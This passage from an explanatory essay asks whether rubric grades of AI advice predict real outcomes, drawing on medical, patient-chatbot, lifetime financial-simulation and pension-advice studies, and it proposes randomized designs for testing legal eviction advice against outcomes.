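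The grades may also have improved more than the care did. The experts judged visits from the written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. In the randomized trial, the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. In the earlier study, the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 graded them.

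Good advice didn't always change what clinicians did. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

But a short-term outcome can miss improvements that a grade reflects. For example, if the tool prevents an unnecessary antibiotic prescription, much of the benefit goes to other people, because fewer bacteria become resistant. Following the patient for two weeks won't show that benefit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for trial designers. Outcomes that can be clearly attributed to the AI tend to matter less to patients, while those that matter most, such as death, have many other causes.

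### Clinicians and patients judging the same conversations

Both Kenyan studies graded clinicians' work, not advice written for patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) came closer to comparing the two grading methods. The researchers randomly assigned American adults to different versions of a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One version had minimal instructions, and the others followed a set sequence, from gathering facts to drafting questions for the doctor.

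Clinicians graded 272 of the conversations with a generic rubric covering safety, appropriateness, completeness and fit with the patient's situation. After 460 conversations, patients gave overall judgments, such as how prepared and satisfied they felt. Both groups rated the structured versions higher than the basic chatbot. Clinicians rated 67% of the structured conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 51% of the basic chatbot's, and 74% of patients felt prepared after a structured conversation, compared with 57% after using the basic chatbot.

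For individual conversations, however, the researchers found no significant correlation between any of the patients' answers and any of the clinicians' grades. This doesn't establish their conclusion that helpfulness to patients and clinical quality are independent, because they looked only for correlations above 0.30 and would have counted a real correlation of 0.2 as a negative result.

Noisy grades would also hide a stronger relationship. The correlation that researchers observe is smaller than the true one:

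Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Only one clinician graded each conversation. If that grade had a reliability of 0.5 and the patient's rating had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30. More than 90% of conversations also got good marks for safety, so the safety grades had little variation for patients' ratings to match. The study is good evidence that a patient's satisfaction can't replace a clinician's grade, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

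The researchers also asked patients two weeks later how their appointment had gone. Of the 95 who replied, only 59 had seen a clinician, including 13 who had used the basic chatbot. About 72% of those who had used a structured version said they raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% (nine of 13) in the basic group. If one more person in the basic group had said so, that group would have had the higher percentage.

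### Following financial advice for a lifetime

Two weeks is far too short to judge advice about retirement, and researchers can't follow people for 60 years before reporting on a model, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated those years in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. They then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings and live to 90 at most.

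For each year of an imaginary person's life, the simulation does the following:

1. It picks a request written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with the imaginary person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the request, and a second model turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
3. The simulation draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns, which determine the person's finances for the next year.

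People who followed the advice did better than the survey respondents in several ways. Nearly all had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while over 20% of respondents in every age group had less. Nearly all held stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share of their savings in stocks fell after about age 45, in line with standard economic theory.

The results also depended on who wrote the requests. The researchers repeated the simulation using requests from one group at a time, keeping every pay change, job loss and market return the same.

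| Requests written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower savings |

Most of the gap between men and women in recommended stock funds seems to come from what they asked. When the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to requests that hadn't revealed the writer's gender, the label accounted for only a third of the gap.

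Answers to women's requests put an average of only three percentage points less in stocks than answers to men's. A grader reading one answer at a time would probably miss such a difference. A careful adviser could give either allocation full marks, yet the gap adds up to $60,000 over a working life.

More wealth at 60 doesn't necessarily mean better advice. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend saving more than the theory can easily justify. Economists usually assume that people value next year's well-being at β times this year's, with β just below 1. To match GPT-5.2's advice, Choukhmane and colleagues needed a β of 1.034, which makes well-being 30 years from now worth about 2.7 times as much as well-being today (1.034³⁰). Someone who followed the advice might go without things they needed at 30, even though they would have plenty of money at 60.

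The advice also handled unemployment poorly. After a job loss, income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with enough savings to avoid such a sharp cut. Advice to reduce spending could easily earn points under a rubric because it sounds prudent. The recommended cuts were smaller when the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed, structured one, so what users leave out may matter in finance as it does in medicine.

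A simulation can show where advice leads if people follow it exactly and the assumptions about pay and markets hold, but not whether people would follow it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees, who divided an imaginary pension among 11 products and could earn a bonus based on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choice.

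The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had followed the advice and 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They ended up 0.37 apart. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and those who did typically made about half the recommended change.

If people responded similarly to GPT-5.2's advice, a three-percentage-point gap in recommended stock holdings would shrink to about one point, and the differences in wealth would probably shrink too. When people follow advice only partly, bad advice also does less damage. Many rubrics award points for explanations, but giving reasons had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the recommendations. People may still value an explanation because it helps them understand the decision.

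Choukhmane and colleagues didn't have anyone grade GPT-5.2's answers, but their method would make it fairly easy to compare grades with outcomes. Experts could score the answers with a rubric, lay users could rate them, and researchers could use the simulation to check which scores went with better lifetime results. Those results would need to count spending throughout life, not just wealth at 60, or the test would favor advice to save too much.

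### Why winning a case is a poor test of legal advice

None of the legal AI studies discussed above tracked whether people went on to file a response, meet a deadline or keep their home. Yang and colleagues recorded which answers lawyers preferred, and Schneiders and colleagues asked people whether they would act on an answer. These studies can't show whether well-graded legal answers help the people who receive them, though a trial that measured such outcomes may exist elsewhere.

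Whether a client wins depends heavily on the facts, the judge and the other side's lawyer, so wins are an imperfect measure of advice, though the most obvious one. Good advice can also lead to fewer wins. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction. Fifty have a strong defense and an 80% chance of winning in court, and the other 50 have a weak defense and a 10% chance.

| Advice | Cases in court | Wins | Win rate |
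|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone should fight | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Only tenants with a strong defense should fight, and the rest should negotiate | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The first approach produces more wins and the second a higher win rate, but you can't tell from either figure which is better, because that depends on what the 50 tenants who negotiated got. If most got two extra months to move and avoided a court judgment, they may be better off than if five had won and 45 had lost. A service could also raise its win rate by turning away tenants with difficult cases.

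Researchers could instead measure whether tenants filed a response on time and attended their hearing. Court records usually show both, and advice affects them more directly than it affects the verdict. But a tenant can file a useless response on time, so experts would also have to grade the responses, and the outcome measure would then depend partly on their grades.

### How to test grades against outcomes

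A proper test would grade the same answers by both methods and then follow the people who received them. A correlation between high scores and good outcomes wouldn't be enough to show that better answers help, because difficult cases tend to produce both worse answers and worse results. If a tenant with no defense gets a low-scoring answer and is evicted, the score appears to have predicted the eviction, even though a perfect answer might not have prevented it.

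Random assignment deals with this problem. An eviction advice service could generate two answers to each tenant's question and send one at random. Some lawyers would score both answers with a case-specific rubric, while other lawyers and lay readers would each choose between them without one. If the rubric scores predict outcomes, tenants who received the higher-scoring answer should file on time more often than those who received the other. The same comparison could test the choices made by the other lawyers and the lay readers.

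A large service could manage the sample sizes required. If the better answer raised on-time filing from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the grading methods would take more people, because researchers can learn which method is right only from pairs on which the methods disagree. If a rubric and lay readers favored different answers in 30% of pairs, the service would need about 10,000 tenants to get 3,000 cases of disagreement.

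None of the studies described here did all of this. Tan and colleagues came closest, since they collected clinicians' grades and patients' ratings of the same conversations and asked about the appointment afterwards. But they used the follow-up only to compare versions of the chatbot, and 59 appointments would have been too few to compare conversations with high and low grades.

Even a large trial couldn't test the most dangerous mistakes, because no service could knowingly send a tenant the wrong deadline or a patient the wrong dose. Imaginary cases like those Bean and colleagues used are better suited to studying such mistakes. Researchers could show participants answers with and without a planted error, record what they would do next, and see whether the answers with higher grades led to safer decisions.
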